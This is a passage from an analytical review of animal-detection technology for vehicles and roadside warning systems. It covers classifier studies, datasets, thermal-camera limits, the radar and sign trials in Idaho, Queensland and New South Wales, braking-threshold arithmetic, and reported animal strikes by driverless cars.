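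Kämä and Peltonen's network is a classifier, not a detector, because it decides whether a whole picture shows a deer or a person and does not locate the animal. They built 27 versions, trained them on public thermal pictures of deer and people, and tested them on the zoo pictures and other pictures of people. The best version was right 99.8% of the time and the worst 44.7%, which is worse than guessing. Small changes made large differences, and one design scored 95.4% after 50 passes through the training pictures but 49.3% after 100.

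When the network was trained on the zoo pictures and tested on the public ones, the best result was 88.0%, and in 5 of the 15 runs it labelled every picture as a person. The smaller training set may explain this. It may also be that the network learned to tell the picture collections apart, because the deer and the people came from different collections, with different cameras and in some cases different colouring. A network that did so would score very well on a mixture of the same collections, and in that test 11 of the 15 runs classified every picture correctly.

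### What the scores can support

The table sets these studies side by side. The results use different measures, so a higher number does not mean a better detector.

| Study | Animal | Training pictures | Method | Main result | Test from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues | Kangaroo | 12,000 simulated depth images | Faster R-CNN | Average precision 92.1% simulated, 86.2% live | None reported |
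| Li and colleagues | Cassowary | 89 web photographs, then 4,000 to 6,000 images at a time, mostly from the site | YOLOv8, retrained nine times | 78.5% of images within 100 m; 194 of 200 sightings | No, fixed cameras |
| AlNujaidi and colleagues | Camel | Up to 250 web pictures | YOLOv8 | Average precision 88.1%, or 63.2% over stricter overlaps | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Cow and dog | COCO only | Mask R-CNN | Average precision 79.5% and 81.1% | Recorded dashcam clips only |
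| Kämä and Peltonen | Reindeer | 1,684 public thermal pictures, half of them deer | Classifier of whole pictures | 44.7% to 99.8% correct | No |

None of the researchers reports running their system in a moving car. The Indian study comes closest, because its clips were filmed from cars, but its software processed them afterwards. Only Li and colleagues counted false alarms over weeks of ordinary traffic.

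Small test sets also give imprecise scores. If a fifth of the 250 camel pictures were for testing, and the detector found the camel in 44 of those 50, its recall would be 88%, but that result would be consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 76% to 94%. The five-point gap between the best two camel detectors could then be due to which pictures ended up in the test set. In the reindeer study, Kämä and Peltonen chose their best networks by their scores on the test pictures, and the best of 27 will usually score higher on those pictures than on new ones.

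The number of images can overstate how much evidence there is. Li and colleagues evaluated their detectors on 4,577 images of cassowaries from 38 sightings, and successive images of one bird crossing a road are nearly identical. There were probably fewer individual birds than sightings, since none appeared for almost two weeks in June. Detecting a few resident birds at one site doesn't show that a detector can find others elsewhere.

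Web photographs are also biased, because people post pictures in which the camel is easy to see. A detector trained and tested on such pictures never has to find a distant animal behind a bush, or avoid mistaking a boulder on an empty road for a resting camel. In the camel and reindeer tests, every picture contained an animal or a person. A detector with only one class also doesn't have to tell a camel from a horse.

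The studies indicate that none of these animals looks too unusual for a camera-based detector to recognise. A detector pretrained on COCO can learn to find camels from a few hundred ordinary pictures, in under an hour of training on a single graphics card. Kangaroos vary more in shape, but a network could still learn all three of the simulated activities together. So if a car on sale does not recognise a local species, the cause is more likely to be a lack of suitable training pictures, or a detection threshold that the car maker set too high, than the animal's appearance. The lack of pictures is fairly easy to fix for animals in plain view, but someone still has to go out and film animals at the edge of the headlights.

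### New datasets of animals on roads

Since 2024, researchers have published several datasets aimed at filling the gap. The largest described here is AniDriveQA, which has 12,820 driving images that contain animals, including dogs, deer, moose and elephants. Wang and colleagues searched the video sites Bilibili and YouTube by keyword and took 77,119 frames from 236 videos. They used existing detectors to find animals in the frames and other software to check that each frame showed a road, then had people review what was left. About one frame in six remained, even though the videos had been chosen for their animals.

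The method made it practical to build a large collection, but the filter keeps a frame only if an existing detector has found an animal in it. The collection therefore likely under-represents animals that current software tends to miss, such as a grey kangaroo against grey scrub, although pictures of them would improve a detector most.

Wang and colleagues used half of the images to test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Eight openly available models named the species correctly in 47% to 64% of cases. One that started at 47% reached 74% after training on the other half. Each video supplied 54 images on average, so if the researchers split the collection by image and not by video, some of the test animals may also have appeared in training. Another vision-language model produced the reference answers, which software and people checked. A car can still brake for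 an animal whose species it gets wrong, but in one example in the paper a model also misjudged the danger.

Muzata and colleagues built a smaller dataset for African roads. Of its 3,236 pictures, 1,500 came from two stock-photo sites, 700 from another public collection and 316 from videos. The researchers took the other 720 with their phones in Kenya and Zimbabwe. The 11 classes include potholes, minibus taxis, unmarked speed bumps, wild animals and domestic animals. The wild class contains both elephants and kudus, a kind of large antelope. An elephant can be twice as tall as a kudu, so any distance estimate based on the typical size of the class would be unreliable.

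The best detector on this set was again YOLOv8, with a mean average precision of 79.8% over all 11 classes. Muzata and colleagues then enlarged the set to 15,548 pictures by cropping the originals, changing their brightness, and adding noise and artificial rain. Their main result is 94.2%, a large gain from altered copies of the same pictures. The gain is meaningful only if the test set contained no altered copies of training pictures. Both averages include cars and buses as well as animals.

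*BRAGAN* (Martins, 2025) covers five mammals that often die on Brazilian highways: the lowland tapir, puma, maned wolf, giant anteater and jaguarundi, a small wild cat. It combines real photographs with images from generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to generate images and another to distinguish them from real ones. The generated images add variety only within what the first network has learned from the real ones, so if no photograph shows an anteater from the front at 60 metres, they are unlikely to show that view convincingly. *Dataset Of Animal Images* (Mehta, 2024) contains pictures of eight animals in low light to imitate driving at night, but all except deer are farm animals, pets or rabbits.

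Companies have far more training data. Kämä and Peltonen report that the developers of Night Vision, a thermal system in some Audi, BMW and Daimler cars, gathered several hundred thousand labelled images over eight years, in all seasons. That is at least 15 times as many as in AniDriveQA. The developers did not publish the images or a list of the species the system can detect.

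## Detecting animals at night, from the car and from the roadside

Systems such as Night Vision detect heat because ordinary cameras perform worst when many animals are moving. *Convolutional Neural Networks for night-time animal orientation estimation*, a paper on judging which way an animal faces in infrared images, starts from the premise that most wildlife accidents happen at night. Knyva, Gailius and colleagues (2025) write in *Image Processing Algorithms Analysis for Roadside Wild Animal Detection* that deer and wild boar migrate mostly at night. Transport for NSW, the New South Wales road agency, warns drivers that animals are harder to see at sunrise and sunset.

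Headlights usually show about 450 feet (137 metres) of road straight ahead, according to the thermal-camera maker FLIR, cited in *Use of Vehicle-Mounted Heat Detection Systems to Reduce Animal-Vehicle Collisions* (2016), a review for California's transport department, Caltrans. At 100 km/h a car covers that distance in 4.9 seconds, and a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 75 metres to stop. The 137 metres probably applies to main beam, and drivers see less far when they dip their lights for an approaching car. A dark animal 137 metres away may also reflect too little light for the driver to notice it. The NSW Government's *Wildlife protection at the heart of road technology trials* describes a planned test of whether drivers can avoid animals more easily on a lighter road surface.

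### What a thermal camera adds and lacks

A thermal camera does not depend on headlights, and FLIR claims that its PathFindIR II, an add-on camera for cars, reaches up to four times farther than headlights do.

At that range the camera may register something warm without showing what it is. The PathFindIR II's images are 320 pixels wide and cover a 24° field of view. At 550 metres each pixel covers about 73 centimetres, so a deer 1.5 metres long is two pixels wide. At 200 metres the same deer covers nearly six pixels from the side, but fewer than two if it faces the car. *Recognising wild animals on roads* (Schneider, Mantz and colleagues, 2026) says a warm object should cover at least 3 by 3 pixels for a reliable measurement. A deer facing the car is about 40 centimetres wide, so by that rule this camera could measure it reliably only within about 100 metres.

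A narrow lens gives each animal more pixels but shows less of the roadside. Debao Zhou, who built the roadside deer detector, objected that systems in cars detect only animals directly ahead. He is right at short range, since with a 24° lens an animal 10 metres to the side leaves the picture once the car is within 47 metres. At 100 metres, the picture covers 21 metres on either side, enough to show most animals on the verge.

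A single thermal camera does not measure distance. Software could estimate it from the point where the animal touches the ground, as with an ordinary camera, but a kangaroo's hop causes a larger error when the camera is low, and FLIR's typically sits behind the front grille. If the camera is half a metre above the road, a hop that lifts the kangaroo's feet by 0.11 metres makes an animal 40 metres away appear to be 51 metres away. From the height of a windscreen, the estimate would be 43 metres. With the camera at half a metre, a hop of 0.4 metres would give an estimate of 200 metres.

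### Why a fixed heat threshold fails

The simplest way to find an animal in a thermal picture is to mark everything above a set temperature, which can work well on recordings from a single night. In *Far Infrared Camera Platform and Experiments for Moose Early Warning Systems*, Handel, Yao and colleagues (2009) built a night vision system for cars from consumer electronics. They staged typical encounters between a car and a ridden horse, used in place of a moose, and published the recordings for other researchers. A horse is a reasonable substitute for a moose in size and warmth, but recordings of one horse show little about how a moose's heat changes with its coat and the weather.

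The table shows what happens to a threshold of 15 °C in three kinds of weather. The temperatures are assumed for illustration.

| Conditions | Animal's coat | Road surface | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty night | −2 °C | −8 °C | The software misses the animal |
| Mild night | 20 °C | 10 °C | The software marks only the animal |
| Evening after a hot day | 30 °C | 35 °C | The software marks the animal and the whole road |

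Software can instead look for anything warmer than its surroundings, which would work on the frosty night too. On the hot evening the animal is cooler than the road, so the software would have to look for any difference in temperature, and would then also mark puddles and patches of shade. As the road cools, it reaches the animal's temperature, and for a while the animal has almost no contrast against it. Rain also reduces contrast, because it wets both the fur and the ground and absorbs some of the heat radiation on its way to the camera.

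Schneider and colleagues tested a cheap thermal sensor of 60 by 40 pixels indoors, with a person standing 14.5 metres away. They judged it suitable at that distance up to an air temperature of about 26 °C, which many Australian summer evenings exceed. They automatically adjusted the contrast of their more expensive reference camera before each series of pictures. This adapts the picture to the weather, but the software still has to distinguish a deer from a warm rock by shape.

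### From a Swedish research project to cars on sale

Autoliv, a Swedish maker of car safety equipment, developed such a shape-based detector with the Swedish defence research institute FOI. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, funded the work as project 2009-01102, and its public report on the project is *Night Vision Animal Detection for Active Safety*. The partners aimed mainly to detect the deer family, including moose, because these animals account for more than 90% of animal accidents in Sweden and Germany. They installed a prototype in a car and reported that it detected animals well but its rate of false detections was "somewhat too high". The report gives no figures for either.

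The project's researchers drove at night on roads known for wildlife, and someone in the car started the recorder whenever an animal appeared. They also generated thermal images from 3D animal models, as Saleh and colleagues later did with depth images of kangaroos. The generated images improved detection, most of all for situations that are hard to film, but could not fully replace real ones because the models did not cover every pose and movement. The researchers also developed software to recognise rural roads, which could keep animal warnings from sounding in town.

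*Night vision animal detection* (Forslund and Bjärkefur, 2014) describes Night Vision, the product that Autoliv went on to sell. It runs a cascade of weighted votes, each similar to the first stage of the Ottawa detector, and rejects part of the picture at each stage. If a cascade has ten stages, and each passes 99% of the animals and 40% of everything else, about 90% of the animals and one in 10,000 other patches get through all ten. The cascade saves computing time because it rejects most patches after one or two stages.

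Software that searches a picture at many positions and sizes may check 50,000 patches, so this example would still leave about five false positives per picture. Autoliv added a tracker, which follows each animal's movement, and a separate validation step to remove false detections. Forslund and Bjärkefur report that the system detects animals up to 200 metres away with "very few false warnings". At 100 km/h that gives the driver 7.2 seconds. The abstract gives no rate of false warnings per hour or per kilometre, so the improvement on the 2009 project is hard to judge.

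Mercedes-Benz introduced animal detection on the 2014 S-Class as part of Night View Assist Plus. Popular Science's *Infrared Car System Spots Wildlife On The Road From 500 Feet Away* (2013) lists cows, moose, horses, deer, camels and wild boar among the animals it could recognise, but not kangaroos. Autoliv had catalogued thousands of animals on five continents, and the upgrade from pedestrians to animals took five years. The car highlighted the animal on a display and, if danger was imminent, sounded an alarm and prepared the brakes. European versions also pointed a spotlight at the animal, a feature US regulators had not yet approved. In all these versions, the driver still had to brake.

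Caltrans found no independent evaluation of the thermal kits that owners can add to their cars, and no research on how drivers respond to animal alerts from such systems. Its report cites two publications on Autoliv's factory-fitted system, one of them by an Autoliv employee. FLIR warns in its manual that detection may work poorly or not at all during the day.

Audi and BMW were also using Night Vision by 2014. A search found no current list of models that offer it, so it is unclear which cars on sale in 2026 detect animals with a thermal camera.

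### Volvo's decision against infrared

The infrared camera in Volvo's 2012 prototype had a reported range of 30 metres, far short of Autoliv's 200. The two companies may have used different kinds of infrared camera or different standards for what counts as a detection. Magnusson told CarAdvice that he rejected infrared because of cost, heavy rain and thick clothing.

Cost was probably a strong reason Volvo didn't use a thermal camera. Caltrans quotes a 2015 review that put FLIR's kit at $2,500. A car maker buying in bulk would pay much less, but Volvo made animal detection standard on the S90, so every buyer would have paid for the camera. Mercedes-Benz, by contrast, was selling its system on a luxury car.

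The technical reasons are weaker. Heavy rain also affects the ordinary camera that Volvo chose, because it scatters headlight beams. The remark about clothing was about people, but it applies to animals too, since a moose's winter coat keeps heat in much as a padded jacket does. Even so, a thermal camera would often have shown a moose beyond the headlights on a dry night. It could not have replaced the ordinary camera, which Volvo needed to recognise pedestrians and cyclists by day.

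### Sensors beside the road

Roadside systems use similar sensors to monitor the verge. When a computer identifies an animal in the sensor data, a warning sign lights up for a set time so that approaching drivers can slow down. Knyva and colleagues trace the idea to Switzerland in the 1990s and distinguish two designs. A break-the-beam system sends a signal between two posts and reacts when an animal interrupts it, while an area sensor detects animals anywhere in its field of view. They describe a test of a microwave beam in Montana that used horses, llamas and sheep in place of wild animals. The system detected 97% of them but was not working for 40% of the time during a snowstorm.

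A fixed roadside site makes several parts of the problem easier. The sensor only has to detect that an animal is on that stretch, not measure its distance from each car. Few species live there, and the background hardly changes. Knyva and colleagues made use of this on a road in Lithuania by cropping each thermal image to the strip of grass between the road and the forest. This removed heat reflections from the asphalt, which could have caused false alarms.

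They then compared five ways of finding animals in these pictures, including the neural network YOLOv8. The simplest, subtracting one picture from the next and looking for change, was the most accurate, at 87.5%. It found the animal in 92% of the pictures that contained one, but also reported an animal in a third of the empty pictures. These figures imply that the test had more than four pictures with an animal for every empty one. On a real road nearly all pictures are empty, so at the same error rate about 2,700 of the roughly 8,000 pictures their cameras took each day would be false alarms. The real number could be lower, because the empty test pictures may have been harder than usual, but drivers would soon stop paying attention to a sign that lit up this often.

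Subtracting pictures also fails when an animal stands still, because the animal cancels out along with the background. Even a fixed site is not entirely stable. *The Development and Performance Testing of a LAARMA* (Shan, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the full report on the cassowary warning system in Queensland, lists blocked sensors, weather, solar power trouble and a shift in the sensors' angle among the trial's problems.

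### The radar trial near Bonners Ferry

*The Reliability and Effectiveness of a Radar-Based Animal Detection System* (Huijser, Fairbank and Abra, 2017) describes a test of a roadside radar on US Highway 95 in northern Idaho. The radar covered 113 metres of road and was designed to detect deer, elk (wapiti) and other large mammals as they approached. Each direction of traffic had one warning sign, and a thermal camera recorded the site so that the researchers could check the radar.

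The radar missed 2.5% of the animals, well below the 9% maximum that an earlier project had suggested. Up to 24.5% of its detections may have been false positives, compared with a suggested maximum of 10%, but some of these were probably real animals just outside the camera's view. The signs were on for at most 90 seconds an hour, which Huijser and colleagues considered too little time for drivers to get used to them.

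Timing was a bigger weakness. A driver who passes the sign before it lights up gets no warning, so the radar has to detect the animal before the car reaches the sign. Northbound drivers needed 8.4 to 12.6 seconds of warning, depending on which end of the zone the deer crossed, and the radar gave that much for 58% to 68% of deer. Southbound drivers needed 3.2 to 7.5 seconds, which the radar gave for 70% to 85% of deer. Half of the deer stepped onto the road within 15.5 seconds of detection.

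The southbound sign did better because it stood closer to the zone, but this gave drivers less room to stop. At 60 mph (97 km/h) a car covers about 86 metres in 3.2 seconds, but Huijser and colleagues calculated that the sign should be at least 145 to 173 metres before the zone. If it were moved back, drivers would pass it earlier and miss more of the warnings. Huijser and colleagues therefore recommended several signs in each direction, spaced so that drivers can always see the next one. They also advised leaving the signs on longer after the last detection, because for a quarter of the deer the sign was off for at least part of the animal's time on the road.

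### Whether drivers slow down

The table compares the effect of the lit signs in Idaho and Queensland. In Queensland, the researchers measured speeds at two places on the approach and at two in the zone where the birds crossed.

| Trial | Conditions | Change in speed with the sign on |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Summer | No measurable change |
| Idaho | Autumn | −1.1 km/h |
| Idaho | Winter, night | −2.6 km/h northbound, −7.1 km/h southbound |
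| Idaho | Winter, day | +0.6 km/h northbound, +2.9 km/h southbound |
| Queensland | Approach | −4.3 and −3.4 km/h |
| Queensland | Crossing zone | −6.3 and −5.1 km/h |

A warning sign is unlikely to make drivers speed up, so the speed increases on winter days in Idaho probably have another cause, such as different traffic at the times when animals appeared. If other causes can add 2.9 km/h, they can also explain a drop of 1.1 km/h in autumn. The drop of 7.1 km/h on winter nights is more plausibly an effect of the sign, especially since darkness and ice give drivers reason to heed a warning.

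The Queensland signs had a more consistent effect. The speed limit there was 60 km/h, and a car that slows from 60 to 53.7 km/h needs 20% less distance to brake. The team developed the message with focus groups and then a survey of 557 drivers and riders, more of whom thought the sign should name the animal than thought it should not. They kept the sign blank until the cameras detected a cassowary. In a driving simulator, 51 people slowed on the approach to the sign but not significantly in the zone with the bird. On the real road, the drop in speed was larger in that zone than on the approach. Shan and colleagues also report fewer deaths and serious injuries, but they calculated this reduction from the speeds with a standard formula and did not observe it.

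### Sensors in German roadside posts

Schneider and colleagues want to cover whole roads by putting sensors into the marker posts found every 50 metres along German country roads. Each post would monitor a half-circle with a radius of 30 metres. Neighbouring half-circles meet 16.6 metres from the road, so an animal approaching midway between two posts would be in range only from that distance. A deer running at 10 metres per second would reach the road 1.7 seconds later, and a car at 100 km/h covers 46 metres in that time. The warning time would be much longer for a walking deer.

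They argue that all existing systems monitor only 5 to 7 metres of road and need fences to guide animals to that stretch. That may be true of the German installations they describe, but the Idaho radar covered 113 metres without relying on a gap in a fence.

They tested a radar and the cheap thermal sensor in wildlife parks and conclude that the system reliably detects deer up to 30 metres away. The radar results support this conclusion better than the thermal results. At 30 metres each thermal pixel covers a patch about 80 centimetres square, so under their own rule an animal would have to be 2.4 metres long and 2.3 metres high to be detected. The radar detected three deer standing at 18, 25 and 31 metres, but only with the filter for stationary objects switched off. That filter can remove a grazing deer from the radar data, but without it trees and posts show up as well.

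The team also trained a YOLO network on thermal pictures of deer. It found 84.4% of the deer in false-colour pictures and 81.1% in grey ones, with a precision of 85.4% and 83.2%. The test set had only 181 pictures, so if each showed one deer, the gap in recall would be six animals. The pictures came from the expensive reference camera, and the network has yet to work on the cheap sensor intended for the posts. It mostly missed deer 20 metres away or more, or largely hidden by plants.

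### The Monaro Highway trial

In the newest trial, Transport for NSW has installed a warning system on the Monaro Highway, south of Canberra, where drivers mostly hit kangaroos, wombats and deer. The agency's conference abstract, *AI-Assisted Roadside Signage Trial to Reduce Wildlife Vehicle Collisions* (Ravallion, 2026), describes thermal and ordinary cameras linked to a model trained to detect animals on or near the road. The trial mainly aims to find out whether the signs reduce collisions, which the speed measurements in Idaho and Queensland could not show. The agency will also study how drivers respond and how reliable the equipment is. The abstract gives no results, and the trial had only begun by the end of July 2026.

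The agency planned to train the cameras to recognise kangaroos, koalas and wombats at its site in Yennora, in western Sydney. Vázquez (2026), in *Animal Warning System That May Save Lives Begins Trial on Australian Highway*, an article on an animal advocacy site, reports that the test stretch is 300 metres long and the sign reads "ANIMAL ON ROAD SLOW DOWN". Since several species cross there, general wording avoids naming the wrong one.

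Such a short stretch may not have enough collisions to show whether the signs work. If drivers normally hit ten animals a year there, the count would fall to five or fewer about one year in 15 even if the signs did nothing. Comparing the stretch with similar ones without signs over several years would give a firmer result. The president of a local wildlife group told reporters that she had counted up to 30 dead kangaroos at the site, which suggests that strikes are frequent.

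In the petition update *AI signage trial starts on a Michelago to Bredbo 13km stretch*, Streatfeild (2026), who campaigns for wildlife fencing, expects drivers to get used to the signs. The Idaho figure of 90 seconds an hour gives some reason to doubt this, but a road with many kangaroos could light the sign far more often. The 13-kilometre stretch probably contains the 300-metre site. *A Doppler Radar-Based Animal Detection System Deployed in Idaho* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2021) estimates that equipping 250 metres of road with a radar like the one near Bonners Ferry costs $60,000. At that price, covering all 13 kilometres would take 52 systems and cost about $3.1 million.

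## When to brake for an animal, and what cars in service have done

When a roadside animal-warning sign lights up by mistake, drivers only slow down a little. A car that brakes by itself has to judge whether an animal will be in its path while it still has room to stop, and people can be hurt if it brakes unnecessarily or fails to brake when it should.

### Stopping distance

The distance a car needs to brake to a standstill is

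d = v² / (2a)

where v is its speed in metres per second and a is its deceleration. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and 8 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt, the braking distance is 48 metres. The car also travels at full speed until the brakes come on. For that delay, the table uses the 0.05 and 1.2 seconds that Volvo Cars gave for its system and for a driver.

| Speed | Braking alone | Total with 0.05 s delay | Total with 1.2 s delay |
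|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 17 m | 18 m | 37 m |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 32 m | 58 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 50 m | 82 m |
| 110 km/h | 58 m | 60 m | 95 m |

Good tyres can stop a car slightly faster than this on dry asphalt. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², braking alone from 100 km/h takes 77 metres.

Automatic braking helps even when it starts too late to prevent a collision. If a kangaroo appears 40 metres ahead of a car doing 100 km/h and stays there, the car would hit it at 45 km/h if a system with Volvo's delay did the braking, and at 93 km/h if a driver did. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the system would remove about 80% of it and the driver about 14%.

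With the deeper network in the Australian kangaroo study, software that waited for three results in a row would take a third of a second, which adds 9 metres to the stopping distance at 100 km/h. The simulated kangaroos in that study were at most 50 metres away, so nearly all of them were too close for a car at that speed to stop in time.

### Predicting where the animal will be

The kangaroos that Kram and Dawson filmed hopped at 4.3 to 9.7 metres per second. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, and in that time those kangaroos would travel 8 to 17 metres. To stop for a kangaroo that is about to cross, the car must therefore start braking while the animal is still that far to the side, which on many country roads means in the scrub. From 50 metres back, an animal 17 metres to the side is 19° from straight ahead, outside the view of a thermal camera with a 24° lens. A driver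 without automatic braking would have to react when the animal was 13 to 28 metres to the side.

The simplest prediction assumes that the animal keeps its present speed and direction. Its sideways position after t seconds is its present sideways position plus its sideways speed times t. The software calculates when the animal will enter and leave the car's path, and brakes if the car would reach the crossing point between those times.

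Suppose the car's path is 1.9 metres wide and the kangaroo is 1.5 metres long. At 6 metres per second, the kangaroo is in the path for 0.57 seconds. The car can miss it without stopping if it arrives 0.57 seconds later than it would have without braking, and braking from 40 metres away achieves that. But the car is still travelling at about 43 km/h when it reaches the kangaroo's crossing point, so it will hit the animal if it stops there.

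This kind of prediction fails when a kangaroo changes direction. Suppose one is hopping alongside the road, 8 metres from the car's path. Its sideways speed is zero, so the software predicts no collision. When the car is 40 metres away, the kangaroo turns towards the road, and at 6 metres per second it enters the car's path just before the car arrives. If the software needs half a second to measure the new direction, the car starts braking 26 metres away and is still doing 68 km/h when it reaches the animal. The software can just as easily brake needlessly for a kangaroo that heads for the road but turns back at the edge.

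A kangaroo cannot change course in the air, so a prediction of its path is reliable for about 0.3 seconds at a time. Deciding whether to brake requires a prediction 1.8 seconds ahead, which spans about four landings, and the animal can turn at each one. If the software also misjudges the distance during each hop, it will get the time of arrival wrong.

If engineers instead assumed that a kangaroo may go in any direction at its top speed, the car would brake hard for every animal grazing within 17 metres of its path, which would make some Australian roads undrivable at dusk. Slowing down early is a better compromise. A car that drops from 100 to 80 km/h when it detects a kangaroo on the verge needs 32 metres to stop instead of 50, and slowing down causes passengers little inconvenience if the animal stays where it is.

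Some evidence suggests that drivers will slow down themselves if they get a specific warning. SINTEF's *Watch out* tested 49 people in a driving simulator with moose and traffic jams on the road. None of them responded to ordinary moose signs. Half also got warnings on a small display in the car, and they slowed by 10 km/h at once and later braked in a controlled way. The others kept their speed and had to brake suddenly. Every warning was correct because the researchers had placed the moose, and drivers might respond less after a few false ones.

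### The cost of braking for nothing

A braking system rarely knows for certain what is ahead, so engineers have to choose how sure it must be. Let p be the probability that a real animal is in the way, M the harm that braking would prevent if it is, and F the harm that braking would cause if it is not. Braking is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which happens when p is above

F / (F + M)

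If a needless stop does one-fiftieth as much harm as hitting the animal, the car should brake once it is 2% sure that an animal is in its path. If a needless stop does a quarter as much harm, the car should wait until it is 20% sure.

Most of the harm from needless braking comes from the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second apart, and the first brakes at 8 m/s². If the second driver reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes just as hard, the second car hits the first at about 34 km/h. With a two-second gap, it would stop with 22 metres to spare. A car with rear-facing sensors could therefore brake on weaker evidence of an animal when the road behind is empty.

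Braking can lead to a crash even when the animal is real. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that one of its cars slowed and changed lanes for a dog and a car behind ran into it. The Waymo's passenger went to hospital with minor injuries. A copy of the report, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, is on a website that tracks driverless fleets. Rear-end collisions are also the most common type in Espeland's *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (2026), an NHTSA presentation on crashes of automated vehicles, where they made up 31% of 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles. Espeland does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed hard braking.

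Magnusson's plastic-bag argument implies that a car should brake only when p is high. The argument is strong for the system he was defending, which brakes hard at highway speed with a driver in charge, but weaker for gentle braking, where F is small. A car that slowed gently for any unidentified object about the size of an animal would sometimes slow for a bag, but it would also slow for a kangaroo it could not recognise.

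There is little published evidence on how often current cars brake for nothing. A reviewer who drove more than 1,000 km with Tesla's driver-assistance system wrote in techAU's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) in Australia* (2025) that "phantom braking", as drivers call it, was "completely gone". But a single trip of that length without a fault is still statistically consistent with one every 330 km or so, or about 45 a year for someone who drives 15,000 km annually.

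### Why large animals came first

Magnusson told CarAdvice that Volvo chose its first animals by asking "What could we do to save the most lives?" He gave no crash-test results for different species, but height and mass account for much of the difference in how dangerous they are to hit.

A moose's long legs hold most of its weight above the bonnet of an ordinary car, so the bumper knocks the legs away and the body hits the windscreen and the front edge of the roof. Cars have a crumple zone in front of the passenger compartment but almost nothing between the windscreen and the people behind it. A dog is low enough for the bumper to take the impact. An upright kangaroo carries most of its weight around its hips, roughly level with the front of the car, but a large male in mid-hop could come over the bonnet.

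If a car travelling at 100 km/h brings an animal up to its own speed in a tenth of a second, a 400 kg moose would press on the car with an average force equal to the weight of 11 tonnes, an 80 kg kangaroo with about 2.3 tonnes, and a 25 kg dog with 0.7. The figure for the moose is probably too high, since part of its body may slide over the roof. Even so, the windscreen and roof would have to take several times the force that a large kangaroo exerts on the strongest part of the car.

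The physical argument supports putting moose first better than death rates do, because the available counts differ so much. By the counts from Sweden and Michigan, a moose collision is about seven times as likely to kill someone in the car as a deer crash. But AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 350,000 police-reported crashes involving deer and other large animals in the United States in 2017, with 42,000 injuries and 300 deaths. That is about one death per 1,170 crashes, roughly the same as for moose in Sweden, although most large animals on American roads are deer. The national estimate probably includes motorcyclists, and perhaps drivers who left the road without touching the animal.

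Magnusson's test also depends on how often cars hit each animal. Moose are a sensible first choice for Sweden, but Australia has no wild moose and tens of thousands of kangaroo collisions a year. A car sold in Australia would therefore save more lives by detecting kangaroos, even if hitting one is much less likely to kill the driver than hitting a moose.

### Cats, dogs and swerving

Magnusson was blunter about small animals. He told CarAdvice that he likes cats, but that hitting one is not a safety issue, only "a pity" for its owner. His reasoning counts only harm to people, which makes an emergency stop on a highway for a cat hard to justify.

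Animal-welfare groups reject that basis. The No Kill Advocacy Center, an American campaign group, calls in *Waymo hits a dog* for a law requiring automated cars to brake for cats and other small animals. It argues that the technology already exists but companies have not used it, and cites a 2022 paper on why AI ethics should include animals. In the braking rule, this would mean including the animal's life in M, which would lower the threshold everywhere but matter most in towns. At 40 km/h a car stops in 8 metres and the traffic behind is slow too, so braking for a cat puts few people at risk. At 110 km/h the same stop takes 58 metres and could injure the people in the car behind, so a law that took no account of speed would be hard to defend.

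People also swerve for animals, and this weakens Magnusson's position even if only human safety counts. North Carolina's transport department tells drivers not to swerve for deer because they could lose control and have a worse crash (NCDOT, 2021). Swerving is tempting because it takes less road than stopping. At 100 km/h, a car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² moves 2 metres across in 0.9 seconds and 25 metres of road, half its stopping distance. But it is then heading for the oncoming lane or the trees, and the driver needs about the same distance again to straighten up.

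Some drivers swerve for a dog by reflex, but fewer might do so if the car had already begun to brake in a straight line. Detecting small animals could therefore protect the people in the car as well as the animal. The benefit depends on how many crashes begin with a swerve for a small animal, and the official counts cited here do not list those crashes separately.

### What driverless cars have hit

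Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving. Espeland classified those reports up to June 2025. Of the 1,437 light-vehicle crashes, 144 were single-vehicle impacts at the front of the car, and 21 of these involved a pedestrian or an animal. Based on the percentages in Espeland's presentation, about 10 driverless cars and 3 cars with a safety driver on board struck an animal while the automated system was driving. These counts exclude animals that went under a wheel or hit the side if the analysts put those crashes in another category. Espeland presents the counts as descriptive and makes no claim about safety.

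Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco* reports a later count by the San Francisco Chronicle that covers only Waymo. The Chronicle found at least 14 animal collisions in NHTSA's data between mid-2021 and late 2025, five of which killed the animal.

Comparing Waymo's rate of animal strikes with that of human drivers does not show that its cars are better at avoiding animals. By June 2026 the cars had driven 220.6 million miles with no human at the wheel, according to zecar's *Tesla Robotaxi drives into bollards in Austin*. Fourteen strikes over that distance is one every 16 million miles, although the true rate is higher because the strike count ends months before the mileage does. On State Farm's odds, an American who drives 13,000 miles a year would hit an animal once every 1.9 million miles. But Waymo drives mainly in cities, while deer strikes are mostly rural, and State Farm's claims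 include rodent damage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and NHTSA revised the reporting rule in 2025.

The individual reports are more informative about how strikes happen. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records* reproduces 2,686 of them, but only for vehicles in the fleets the site tracks. The companies write the accounts, and they do not have to report an animal that the car avoided.

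The case most like a rural collision happened in Burlingame, California, at 1:03 a.m. one night in May 2026. Waymo wrote that a deer ran into the road from the right and that the front right of its car hit it, as Platform Aeronaut shows. The car was doing 48 mph (77 km/h), and the report lists damage but no injuries. A car at that speed needs about 30 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds without braking. A deer running at 10 metres per second would have been 14 metres from the car's path when the car had to start braking to stop in time.

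In the city cases, the animals mostly came from the side, some of them from behind parked cars:

- In San Francisco in June 2026, a dog came out between two parked cars at night. The Waymo slowed and steered left, but the dog ran into its front right side and was injured, in an account on Platform Aeronaut.
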